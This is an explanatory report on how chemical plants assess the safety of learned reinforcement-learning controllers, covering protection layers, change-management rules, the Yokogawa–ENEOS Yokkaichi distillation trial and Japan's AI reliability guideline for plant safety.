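# Safety assessments before field trials of AI control in chemical plants

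## What has to be checked before a learned controller runs part of a chemical plant?

A learned controller is a control program whose behaviour comes from training on data or a simulator rather than from rules that engineers wrote. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes actions more likely if they lead to higher scores. A few chemical companies have let a learned controller move valves in a working plant. In the Yokkaichi trial, a reinforcement-learning controller from the Japanese automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation column for 35 days in early 2022, at a plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

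Field trials of learned controllers in chemical plants remain rare. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes this to strict safety and stability requirements, since one badly chosen control action can damage equipment or start instability that spreads through the system. Before a trial begins, somebody therefore has to judge either that the controller won't take such an action or that the rest of the plant will keep it from causing harm. Chemical engineers have long experience protecting plants from bad control actions, but much less experience judging learned controllers.

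### Layers of control and protection

One example is a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A heater at the bottom, called the reboiler, boils the liquid. Lighter components leave as vapour at the top and heavier ones as liquid at the bottom. The level, temperature and pressure in the column have to stay within limits.

Simple feedback loops do most of this work. A PID loop (proportional, integral, derivative) compares one measurement, such as the liquid level at the foot, with a target called the setpoint. It then moves one valve according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) reports that PID dominates this bottom layer, although such loops are hard to tune where the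 process is complex or drifts over time. Above these loops, many plants have advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to coordinate several variables. Its best-known form is model predictive control (MPC). Operators monitor and run all of this through the plant's computers, called the distributed control system (DCS). There they can also take a loop out of automatic and set the valve themselves.

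Several layers of protection act when normal control fails. Alarms alert an operator. Interlocks are automatic logic that blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a limit is reached. The next layer is the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and shut-off valves and brings the plant to a safe state whatever the normal controls do. *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System*, an article by Akai from Yokogawa, explains that the international standard keeps this system separate from the control system, and forbids even a shared sensor, because a single failed sensor could otherwise disable both control and protection. The last layer is the relief valve, which opens when the pressure gets too high.

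Engineers put numbers on these layers. Purdue University's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) Participant Training* works through a column whose pressure loop fails and drives the overhead valve towards closed, so that pressure builds. The slides assume that such a loop fails once in ten years and that the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. Neither the operator nor an interlock in the ordinary control system earns any credit in this example, which gives a rupture frequency of

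0.1 per year × 0.01 = 0.001 per year.

The target is 0.00001 per year, a hundred times lower. To reach it, the slides propose a safety instrumented function that shuts two fuel valves on the reboiler when two of three pressure transmitters read too high. Closing either valve is enough to stop the heat.

A better everyday controller does very little to lower the calculated rupture frequency. Under *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a plant cannot claim fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for an ordinary control system. That is about one in eleven years, close to the Purdue figure. The guidance also counts a control system's failure as part of how an accident starts, and never counts the system as a defence against one. Akai likewise says that a highly reliable control system does not justify a weaker safety system. A plant that replaces a PID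 loop with a learned controller therefore gains no safety credit, however smoothly the column runs afterwards, but if the new controller fails dangerously once a year, the rupture frequency goes up tenfold. HSE wants the assumed failure rate to be based on operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data, and a controller that is the first of its kind has little operating experience or industry data behind it.

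The arithmetic also holds only if the layers are in service. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described an accident at a plant where pressure control was in manual, the high-pressure interlock was bypassed, and staff had disabled the relief valves because they leaked. The site routinely disabled protections to keep production going.

### What the learned controller takes over

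A learned controller can take over normal control work at different levels. Bloor and colleagues describe programs that act as the feedback controller, programs that only tune a PID loop, and programs that choose setpoints for an MPC layer, which then enforces the constraints. The level matters to a reviewer because a program that directly sets the manipulated variable, such as a valve opening, is restricted only by whatever limits the engineers add, whereas a program that sets a target still has an ordinary controller underneath it. None of these arrangements requires changes to the alarms, the safety instrumented system or the relief valves.

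The assessment should also establish whether the controller will run in advisory or closed-loop mode. In advisory mode, the AI proposes settings and an operator decides whether to enter them. In closed-loop mode, the AI's output goes to the plant without a person approving each move. HSE drew this distinction in early guidance, which lists parts of the current safety standard as drafts. It says that expert systems normally support operators, and that anyone who uses a "learning system for direct process control" should treat it as novel and assess the risks accordingly.

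Advisory mode is the more cautious choice, but the operator will not catch every bad suggestion. HSE usually assumes that a person fails to take the correct action one time in ten when the plant needs it, and one time in a hundred at best. Those figures are for responding to a dangerous situation, not for approving advice. Still, an operator who has accepted two hundred sensible suggestions is unlikely to scrutinise the next one very hard.

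### The reviews that a change has to pass

Plants do not leave modifications to the engineer who thought of them. They use management of change, a procedure for reviewing and authorising a modification before anyone makes it. In the United States this is a legal duty for processes that hold dangerous chemicals above set quantities, such as 10,000 pounds of flammable gas in one place. The rule is 29 CFR 1910.119, which eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* reproduces. Before any change, the employer's procedure must address:

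- the technical basis for it
- its impact on safety and health
- modifications to operating procedures
- the time period it needs
- who has to authorise it

Workers whose tasks it affects must have their training before start-up.

The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the existing design specification. It does not mention AI, but OSHA, which enforces it, lists computer program revisions, experimental equipment, and altered alarms and interlocks as examples of changes in its *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)*. Temporary changes, including trials, must follow the same procedure and have a time limit. Such changes have "caused a number of catastrophes over the years".

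The employer largely decides how deep the review goes. OSHA accepts a checklist for a minor, well-understood change. For a complex one, it suggests that a hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments, "may be appropriate". Two employers could therefore install the same learned controller and both comply, yet know very different amounts about what it might do.

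The best-known form of hazard evaluation is the HAZOP, or hazard and operability study. New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe a team of about five to eight people, with an independent chair and people who run the plant among its members, going through the process diagrams pipe by pipe. For each part they state what it should do. They then apply guide words such as "more", "less" or "no" to flow, pressure, temperature and level, and for each deviation they work out causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any further action. "More level" at the foot of a column might produce a record like this one, where the last row exists only because of the learned controller:

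| Cause | Consequence | Safeguards | What the team needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom outlet valve shut while feed continues | Column fills; liquid reaches the overhead pipework and the relief valves | High-level alarm and operator; interlock that stops the feed | Does the alarm leave enough time to act? |
| Level transmitter reads too low | Controller holds liquid back; column fills | Second, separate transmitter | Do the alarm and the controller depend on the same transmitter? |
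| Learned controller holds liquid back in conditions absent from its training | Column fills | Limits on its output; return to PID control | What triggers the return, and at what level? |

Overfilling a column led to deaths at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *BP issues recommendations to prevent recurrence of fatal explosion*, the night shift left the column base at 100% level with the high-level alarm active. The day shift resumed feeding at 9:52 a.m., and nobody opened the valve for the bottom product until 12:41 p.m. *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, from the CSB (the US agency that investigates chemical accidents), reports that the relief valves opened but discharged into a drum whose stack was open to the air, and that the explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180. The problem persists. CSB's *Fatal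 Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), on a 2022 accident, also lists liquid overflow prevention among the safety issues, along with alarm flood.

For complicated control computers, the New South Wales Department of Planning advises a separate study, called a CHAZOP, and considers the plant's HAZOP incomplete until a team has done a CHAZOP or an equivalent study. Computers have their own failure modes. For example, one broken input/output card can cut off several control and information channels at once.

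The last check is the pre-startup safety review. Under the eCFR text, reviewers confirm that equipment matches its design, that safety, operating and emergency procedures are in place and adequate, that management of change is complete and that everyone has been trained. An existing plant needs this review only when a modification requires a change to the process safety information, which includes safe operating limits and instrument diagrams. A software change that doesn't affect this information might not need the review, but it would still have to go through management of change.

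The US rule also does not require a review of changes in staffing or organisation. The CSB asked OSHA to add this requirement after the Texas City refinery explosion, and in March 2025 it still listed OSHA's response as unacceptable. If a plant cut its control-room crew because an AI had taken over their manual adjustments, the rule would require a review of the software but not of the staff cuts.

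Japan's nearest counterpart is Article 14 of the High Pressure Gas Safety Act, quoted in Ehime Prefecture's permit criteria, *審査基準（申請に対する処分関係）*. Under Article 14, the larger class of producer needs the prefectural governor's permission to alter its facilities or production method, except for minor works. Tochigi Prefecture's *各種手続きについて* treats alterations outside the gas equipment itself as minor, so new control software alone may well not need a permit.

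### What is new for the reviewer

An engineer can work out from a PID loop's settings how it will respond to a rising liquid level. OSHA expects operating instructions for computerised control to describe the software's logic, because otherwise it may not be apparent to the operator. A learned controller has no written logic to include in those instructions. Its designers can list its inputs, its outputs and the score it learned to maximise, but its response to any particular situation depends on trained parameters, and the practical way to find out what it will do is to test it.

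Testing a learned controller covers only the situations that someone thinks to test. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) warn that critical failures may occur in conditions the controller never explored in training, and that a controller trained in a simulator may behave unexpectedly if the real environment differs. Bloor and colleagues note that process engineers typically want the probability of staying within limits to be at least 1 − δ at every time step, with δ very small or zero. The usual methods of constrained reinforcement learning satisfy limits only on average, so one run in a thousand could still exceed them badly. Bloor and colleagues consider this insufficient for most engineering systems.

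*RL-STPA* offers a partial remedy by adapting an established hazard analysis, in which analysts look for control actions that would be unsafe in a given context, to programs that they cannot break down into parts. Analysts divide the task into phases, run the trained program through each one while adding sensor noise, delays and sluggish actuators, and note where it fails. The results define an operating envelope and show what to change in training. The method was demonstrated on a delivery drone, not a chemical plant, and gives no formal guarantee. But the basic approach of finding the conditions in which the program behaves safely, then keeping it within them, also applies to chemical plants.

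Some of these checks have to be repeated after retraining. Senczyszyn and colleagues have analysts return to an early step whenever the training changes, because the program they analysed is no longer the one that will run. Under OSHA's definition, a retrained controller would be a program revision, so the plant would have to review it as a new change. A controller that kept learning while it ran would be even harder to fit into this process, because management of change authorises one modification at a time.

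### Hazard review, AI assessment, performance test

Companies can mean different things when they report that they checked an AI controller for safety. In a hazard review of the plant, a team looks for anything that could go wrong with the column, treating the controller as one of many possible causes, and judges whether the layers of protection are sufficient. The team produces a list of actions, sometimes with accident frequencies like the one above.

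An assessment of the AI component is narrower and covers only whether the program's training and behaviour meet set quality levels. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical version. The method simulates a trained controller under noise, delay and drift, and scores it on violations of limits, worst cases and speed of recovery. It clears the controller only if a cautious estimate puts the chance of a failing score at 5% or less; when the evidence is unclear, the plant stays on PID or MPC. In simulations of papermaking and of a standard chemical-plant benchmark, 4.4% of the controllers it cleared were unfit, against 8.6% for the best rival method. This is useful, but the 5% limit can't be compared with the 0.00001 per year in the Purdue example, because it is a share of simulated scenarios and a failing score is not an explosion. In the papermaking case, for example,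 the "safety constraints" are the weight and moisture of the paper.

A performance test shows whether the controller keeps the product within specification, holds levels stable and uses less steam. It can expose a bad controller quickly, but it is weak evidence about rare failures. Suppose dangerous failures occur at random, at the usual assumed rate of one in ten years. A controller would then have about a 99% chance of completing a 35-day run without one. A controller that failed dangerously ten times as often, once a year on average, would still have about a 91% chance.

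## What was tested at Yokkaichi, and in what order?

The Yokkaichi trial began in August 2020 as a joint project of Yokogawa and JSR. JSR later sold the plant's business to ENEOS Corporation, and in April 2022 the business became a separate company, ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story with staff interviews, traces the idea to Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa, who wanted to find out whether a learned controller could run part of a real plant. Kobuchi took it to Masataka Masutani, the head of production engineering on the JSR side. The two had served together on the committee that wrote Japan's official guideline on assessing AI in plants. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) subsidised the work.

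### The column and its two valves

The plant produces butadiene, a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber for tyres, seals and hoses. One distillation column separates it from hydrocarbons with very similar boiling points, so a small disturbance can spoil the product. The column is heated by steam, which is dependable but costs money, and by waste heat from other processes, which costs little but varies in supply.

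Operators had to adjust two valves by hand to keep the liquid level steady and use as much of the waste heat as possible. They did this about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The article covers a 2026 talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials. It is the fullest recent account of the trial, but Yokogawa sponsored the coverage and Sakura was speaking at Yokogawa's user conference.

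Plant staff had already tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and with APC. Rain or snow could cool the column suddenly, and the composition of the feed changed from day to day. Each valve also affected the level, and one employee said that a person cannot operate both at once. Staff described the workload as heavy, and it continued day and night. *スマート保安事例集*, METI's collection of cases from the subsidy programme, puts the expected saving at about 70 person-days a year, or roughly a minute per adjustment at 96 adjustments a day.

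Sakura's team chose this task because it involved frequent manual adjustments, a clear objective and useful data, and they did not want to replace PID or APC where these already worked. The choice also made sense for safety, because nobody had to remove a proven automatic loop and the operators already knew how to run the valves themselves. However, the controller would set the manipulated variables directly, with no ordinary loop underneath to limit the effect of a bad decision, and a column can overfill if control of its level is lost.

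### How FKDPP learns

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller's algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. It grew out of robotics. *Practical Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Complex Robot Systems with High Dimensional States* (Cui, 2017) describes its direct forerunner, KDPP, which learned to unscrew a bottle cap with a robot hand. Robot hands and chemical plants both have many sensor readings, a great many possible actions and few opportunities to practise.

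Learning proceeds in a loop:

1. The program reads the current state, such as levels and temperatures, and chooses an action.
2. It receives a score for the result.
3. It updates its estimate of the long-term score that each action leads to from each state.
4. It shifts its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, towards those with higher estimates, and starts again.

The fourth step is where things tend to go wrong. After only a little practice the estimates are poor, and a program that trusts them completely can jump to a much worse policy. KDPP builds on a method called dynamic policy programming, which charges the program for changing its mind. In simplified form, the program maximises

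expected score − (1/η) × KL(new policy ‖ old policy).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities of choosing each action are from the old ones. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. A smaller η penalizes change more heavily, so the policy changes in smaller steps. This penalty applies only during training and does not limit how far a valve can move on the plant.

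The "kernel" part lets the program estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from its similarity to states it has already encountered. The "factorial" part deals with the number of possible actions. If each valve has five possible moves, two valves have 25 combinations and ten have almost ten million. In *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020) split the action space into factors to avoid this growth. They tested a close relative of FKDPP on a commercial simulator of a chemical plant, where it learned a stable policy and performed comparably to a state-of-the-art model-based controller.

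Yokogawa often says that FKDPP needs approximately 30 learning trials. Kanokogi, a co-inventor of FKDPP, reports this figure in *Case Study* for a simulated vinyl acetate plant with nine sensors and four valves, and notes that reinforcement learning can otherwise take millions or billions of cycles. He told Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022) that Yokogawa's knowledge of plant control drastically cuts the number of calculations. A trial is probably a whole practice run rather than a single valve movement, since each round of learning in one of Cui's simpler tests used 1,000 samples. Either way, fast learning shortens training without making the result safer, because 30 runs can only teach the program about disturbances that occur in those runs.

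In Yokogawa (2023), a joint press release with ENEOS Materials, Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, calls the design of the score the key to reinforcement learning. The release lists the goals at Yokkaichi but does not give the scoring formula. In *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (Purdum, 2025), Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in general terms that designers define boundaries and the program loses points as it strays from the desired outcome.

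Deducting points for a bad action makes the program less likely to choose it, but doesn't rule it out. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) says hard constraints remain a major challenge in process control, and *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Process Control* (2025) stresses the need to build safety constraints into the learning method. At Yokkaichi, the engineers also put fixed limits on the finished controller.

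### From the simulator to the valves

An untrained reinforcement-learning program starts with more or less random actions, which would be dangerous on a column full of butadiene. According to METI's case collection, a simulator was used because trial and error is difficult on the real plant. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy et al., 2025), written by employees of Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, likewise points to the risk and cost of each trial on a live process. Yokogawa has let FKDPP learn on real equipment, but that was the air conditioning of its own semiconductor plant, on a slow day during a production outage. Kanokogi writes that the company chose an application with minimal safety risk.

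**Simulator.** Yokogawa (2022), a joint press release with JSR, states that the team built its plant model from design information. According to Sakura, the team used actual plant data. They may well have used both, but the difference matters because operating data show how the column has changed from its original design, and the controller learns any errors in the simulator as if they were facts about the column. Gopalakrishnan says that FKDPP does not depend too heavily on simulator accuracy. Yokogawa is more careful on the product page for a related service, where it warns that learning "does not guarantee the generation of the best control model" and that performance varies with the equipment and the quality of the data.

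**Engineering review.** The team next compared the trained controller with past operating data. According to the 2022 release, they checked whether the control was stable and what the controller did when problems occurred. According to Sakura, engineers examined its actions, their safety and the likely energy savings. They went back to training if its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy benefit was unclear.

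That is a good rule, since it lets engineers reject a controller that gets good results for reasons they can't follow. But deciding what is hard to explain takes judgement, and the controller that passed still surprised people. Staff said it sometimes moved the valves in ways no human would think of, and nervous operators phoned during the 35-day run to ask whether they could stop it.

Past data are also a limited test because they record only how the column responded to the operators' decisions. If the controller would have opened a valve further than the operator did, the records cannot show how the level would have changed, and only the simulator or the column itself can be used to find out.

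**Advisory mode** lasted six months. According to the release, the checks on real-time data covered whether control was stable, the product was within specification, and veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions. This was the first stage in which the column responded to the controller's choices, so it was the first real test of the simulator.

Operators screened the controller's suggestions, however, so the ones they rejected never reached the column. Control Global does not report how many they rejected. This would be one of the most useful numbers to have, because six months of advisory mode could pass without an incident whether the controller gave unacceptable advice once a month or every shift.

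The controller's output did not go straight to the valves until the **closed-loop** stage. Rule-based limits restricted the output, the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch the controller off. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned. JSR evaluated the safety and validity of the control system, while Yokogawa built and maintained it. Plant owners normally judge changes to their own plants, but JSR was also a partner in a public demonstration. The first purpose listed in the release is to "demonstrate" that FKDPP can be applied safely, which is not quite the same as testing whether it can.

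METI's collection gives the same order of stages, from simulator training through a safety evaluation to operation with the AI's values as a reference, so the companies don't seem to have tidied up the order afterwards. The collection also describes automatic control as the project's eventual aim.

### Dates and results

The plant's owner and the vendor are the original sources for all the main results.

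| Date | Event or result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | Project starts | Yokogawa and JSR, 2022 release |
| Before January 2022 | Six months in advisory mode | Sakura, in Control Global |
| 17 January to 21 February 2022 | 35 days (840 hours) in closed-loop mode | Yokogawa and JSR, 2022 release |
| April 2022 | Revised model starts work | Yokogawa, customer story |
| March 2023 | Formal adoption after almost a year of further testing; 40% less steam | Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials, 2023 release |
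| 2026 | More than four years of operation without model-related problems | Sakura, in Control Global |

The 35-day run ended at a scheduled shutdown, and its length was not derived from any reliability target. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice president, explains in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that success required at least 30 days under AI control before the shutdown. All the product met its specification, and Sakura reports that nobody took over manually. The companies were slightly more guarded in 2022, when they wrote that "basically, no human intervention was required".

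The companies also called the run a world first, based on Yokogawa's own February 2022 survey of AI that directly changes manipulated variables in chemical plants. They called the formal adoption in 2023 a world first too, based on a search of public sources by the research firm IoT Analytics. Neither search was likely to find a trial that a chemical company had kept private.

Donepudi and colleagues apply the 40% steam saving to the whole column, but in a footnote to the 2023 release, the companies compare only with the steam that the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. Gopalakrishnan says that the customer calculated and approved the corresponding cut in carbon dioxide. The steam saving has little bearing on safety. The accuracy of the level control is more relevant. According to the staff interviews, the controller keeps the level within about 5% of its target, and the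 plant would like to reduce this to 2%.

The first run took place entirely in winter, so the following year was in some ways a better test. By March 2023 the controller had worked in outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and the companies reported stable operation throughout.

### Which model ran for four years?

Yokogawa's customer story says that a new version of the control model, "with even higher stability", started work in April 2022, after the shutdown. Yokogawa had modified the model using information on how the controller had behaved and data analyses from the plant. Yet the 2023 release says the "same AI control model" could stay in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. Hiroshi Tanoguchi, another Yokogawa vice president, repeated this claim to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023), and Donepudi and colleagues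 write that the model resumed without retraining.

These statements may be compatible. The old version might have restarted the column before the new one replaced it, or the companies might mean a later shutdown. Yokogawa doesn't explain which.

This matters to a safety reviewer because the 840 hours are evidence about the version that ran in January and February, while the later years are mostly evidence about its successor. If the revision drew on the 35-day run, as the customer story suggests, it had to be made and checked in at most ten weeks, which is too short for another six months in advisory mode. A shorter check might have been enough for a small adjustment, but Yokogawa doesn't say how large the change was or which stages the new version went through.

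### What 840 hours can and cannot show

The 35-day run is good evidence about ordinary operation. At their old pace, the operators would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time, as the weather and feed changed. If the controller had learned mostly from the simulator's mistakes, this would probably have become clear within days. The run also showed that the connection to the DCS worked and that the operators were willing to leave the controller on.

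The 840-hour run could have missed rare failures. If they occur at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 840 hours is e^(−840λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 0.0036, or one failure every 280 hours. On its own, the run therefore rules out with 95% confidence only a controller that fails more often than about once every 12 days.

Four years of operation gives much better evidence. If there were no dangerous failures in that time, the same calculation rules out a rate worse than about one every 16 months. The plant would need to run for about 30 years without a dangerous failure to support the usual assumption of one in ten years for an ordinary control loop.

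Even this is generous, because a learned controller's failures probably cluster in conditions its training didn't cover rather than arriving at a constant rate. A hazard review would cover faults such as a level transmitter that reads too low, a valve that sticks or a sudden loss of steam, and a column can run for years without some of these happening. Engineers can create such faults in a simulator in an afternoon, so a list of the faults they tried and how the controller responded to each would be better evidence about rare events than several more months of smooth running. The check against past problems was a step in this direction, but the 2022 release does not identify the problems or describe what the controller did.

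Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours also restarts with each new version. The plant's staff were already building the next version when Yokogawa interviewed them for the customer story.

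## How does Japan's official guideline tell a plant to assess an AI system?

The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) set out a method for judging AI components, called a reliability assessment. The guidelines come from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, which brings together METI, the Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA) and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare. Kobuchi and Masutani's committee worked on them.

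The guideline is voluntary, and following it does not exempt a plant from any other law. FDMA sent the first edition to prefectures and fire departments in November 2020 with *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドライン等の送付について* (2020), and the second in March 2021 with *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021). It issued both notices as advice under Article 37 of the Fire Organization Act. A 2020 notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act lets plants use AI in certain inspections and tells them to consider safety by consulting material such as this guideline, but the notification does not cover using AI to control a column.

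The second edition still seems to be the latest, although the ministries promised to keep reviewing the text. The entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, *プラント保安分野AI信頼性評価ガイドライン*, lists no successor. It does list Japan's 2025 AI Act and version 1.2 of the AI Guidelines for Business, issued in March 2026, but neither is specific to plants.

The ministries wanted to help companies move from demonstrations of AI to regular use. One plant owner told them it could trust AI only with unimportant equipment, which might hardly need inspecting anyway. An AI vendor complained that customers were hard to convince. The guideline gives owners and vendors a common vocabulary, and the owner a record to show to its own managers, neighbours and regulators.

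### Three layers of quality

The ministries took the structure of their guideline from a general one on machine learning by the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body. An assessor works through three layers, from top to bottom.

The top layer, quality in use, is what the whole system should achieve for its users. For a program that examines photographs of pipes, the goal might be that nobody overlooks a pipe that needs a visual inspection. The next layer, external quality, is what the AI component must do to meet that goal, such as rarely passing pipes that need inspection. Internal quality covers the data, training, testing and maintenance that should produce such a component.

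External quality has two parts. Risk avoidance concerns individual mistakes that could hurt people or damage the plant, such as missed corrosion. Performance concerns average results over a long period, such as how many needless inspections the program orders.

At this stage the assessor doesn't need a number, and "as low as possible" is enough. The vendor and the plant owner can agree on numerical targets later, based on trial results and the data they have collected. This is practical, since nobody knows in advance how accurate a new component can be. It also lets the companies choose the target after seeing how well the component performs.

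Internal quality has eight axes, which are the same for every AI component:

| Axis | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | The analysis covers all the situations in which the component should work |
| Coverage for distinguished problem cases | The data plan includes risky situations and combinations of them |
| Coverage of datasets | Each of these situations has enough data |
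| Uniformity of datasets | Situations occur in the data about as often as in real operation |
| Correctness of the trained model | The component responds as expected to the data it was built and tested with |
| Stability of the trained model | It responds in a similar way to similar inputs that were not in the data |
| Reliability of underlying software systems | The programs that train and run the component work correctly |
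| Maintainability of qualities in use | Quality does not decline during operation |

The third and fourth axes conflict. Emergencies are very rare in practice, so a dataset that contains many of them misrepresents real operation. The ministries tell developers to balance the two axes but do not give a ratio.

### Choosing the risk-avoidance level

The Liaison Council assumes that machine learning cannot be right every time, so a plant should not rely on it for much of its safety. The risk-avoidance level, or AISL, measures how much the plant relies on it and can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1.

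This numbering comes from the safety integrity level (SIL), which international standards use to grade how dependably a safety function must work. SIL runs from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. At SIL 1, a function that acts only on demand may fail between one in a hundred and one in ten of the times it is needed. A risk-avoidance level of 1 corresponds to SIL 1, and the lower levels subdivide the cases that need no SIL.

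The procedure has five steps:

1. The plant decides whether its safety-related systems as a whole need a SIL assessment. They do if the functional safety standards apply to the equipment, unless an existing risk assessment has already confirmed that the plant is safe, or proven independent systems keep it safe whatever the AI gets wrong. A plant that needs the assessment goes to step 4.
2. Otherwise, the plant looks up the level in the table below. An asterisk means that this simple method won't do, and that the plant must either carry out a SIL assessment or change the design and start again.
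3. If the AI component has an external safety mechanism, meaning separate logic that checks and corrects its output, the level drops by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1.
4. In a SIL assessment, the plant works out how much of the safety function falls to the AI component. The answer must be SIL 1 or no SIL. If it is SIL 2 or higher, the plant has to change the design.
5. SIL 1 becomes risk-avoidance level 1. If the component has no SIL, the plant takes the level from the table and replaces any asterisk with 0.2.

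| Worst harm from a misjudgement | AI output acts directly | AI decides, a person confirms | AI informs, a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | * | * | * |
| Injury that needs medical attention, or damage of 10 million yen or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or damage below 10 million yen | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Minor harm that people at risk could easily avoid | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
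| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The assessor uses the worst applicable harm. Direct damage includes repairs and clean-up but not lost production, which the plant may choose to add.

Unlike the Purdue calculation, the table does not include likelihood. It treats every misjudgement as frequent, which is cautious and means the assessor does not have to estimate a failure rate.

The first column of levels applies to closed-loop mode, where any harm worse than an easily avoided scratch is marked with an asterisk, meaning that the system needs a SIL assessment or a new design. A controller that could cause 5 million yen of damage would get an asterisk if its output went straight to the valves, but would be at level 0.1 if it only informed an operator. The ministries advise companies that plan to automate later to consider in advance how the level would rise.

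The other two columns depend on a person catching the AI's mistakes. The assessor has to establish that a person is involved, but not how much time that person has or how often people in that position notice an error. An operator with thirty seconds to think would therefore get the same credit as one with an hour.

The boundary between these two columns is also hard to draw. The ministries classify a program that warns of abnormalities as "AI decides" and one that proposes operating parameters as "AI informs", although an operator chooses what to do in both cases. For the same minor harm, the warning would be at 0.2 and the proposed setting at 0.1. The reverse is arguable, since an operator can carry out a proposed setting without much thought, whereas a warning prompts an investigation.

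### How other protection lowers the level

An external safety mechanism is one of two kinds of equipment that can reduce the requirements placed on the AI. It acts on the AI's output, for example by blocking a value outside a permitted range. It must run continuously, and its design must be based on a safety integrity level (SIL) assessment. If the mechanism is software, the plant must take particular care that it is independent of the AI component.

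Interlocks and other independent safety systems act on the plant itself, whatever the AI does. They don't qualify for the one-step reduction, but they can lower the level much more, because the assessor may assume they work when judging the worst harm. If they rule out injury and direct damage, the level is 0. The plant may rely on them in the assessment only if it can justify their reliability under functional safety standards.

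A learned controller on a column full of butadiene could therefore correctly be assigned level 0. That level would reflect the assessor's judgement of the interlocks and would indicate almost nothing about how often the controller makes dangerous choices. A low risk-avoidance level means that the assessor demanded less of the AI, though it is easy to misread as a good safety score.

This approach is sensible as long as the other protection is in service. If a plant routinely disables protections, as in the AIChE accident, an assessor who sets the level at 0 still requires very little of the AI.

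### From the level to the developer's work

The plant also sets a performance level. It is 2 if the system must meet a performance target or if the target is especially demanding, 1 if the target is a best effort, and 0 if the developer is still finding out what to measure. Together the two levels determine how strict the internal quality requirements are:

| Internal quality | Risk-avoidance level | Performance level |
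|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Level 2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 1 | none |

The stricter result applies, except for dataset uniformity, which has its own rules. A firm promise to save energy can therefore lead to more careful data checks than the safety assessment alone would require. At risk-avoidance level 0, the guideline sets no special safety requirements, though ordinary quality control still applies.

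At Level 1, developers record the main reasons why quality might decline, such as a change of season or product, and prepare data for the important risk factors and their combinations. At Level 2, they also analyse the risks to the whole system, and their cases should in principle cover every pair of values for the most important factors. Level 3 requires an engineering method such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to its possible causes.

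Four factors with three possible values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but pairwise coverage needs only nine well-chosen cases to include every pair of values. Those cases may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once, such as heavy rain, an unusual feed and low waste heat. At Level 3, developers can choose to cover triples where the risk justifies it.

Developers can meet a requirement or explain why it does not apply. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the same checklist has to cover both AI that analyzes photographs of pipes and AI that controls distillation columns. But two components at the same level may have passed different checks, so a reader needs the explanations to know what each one passed.

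### The guideline's own example

The Liaison Council illustrates the method with a program that detects early signs of an abnormality, from 20 or 30 minutes to a few days before it becomes apparent. Abnormalities are rare, so the program learns what normal operation looks like and flags deviations. An operator checks each alert against other data and decides what to do, which may include shutting down the plant.

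Quality in use has four parts. Three concern risk avoidance: the system should predict abnormalities correctly, identify their location, severity and related variables, and raise the alert early enough to prevent an accident. The fourth concerns performance, and requires that the system not raise so many alerts that checking them takes up the operators' time.

Each then becomes a requirement for the AI component. It must miss as few signs and make as few errors about location, severity and related variables as possible, detect signs by a set time, and keep false alarms below some limit. For each of the first three requirements, the assessor estimates the harm if the component fails to meet it. The highest resulting level applies to the whole component.

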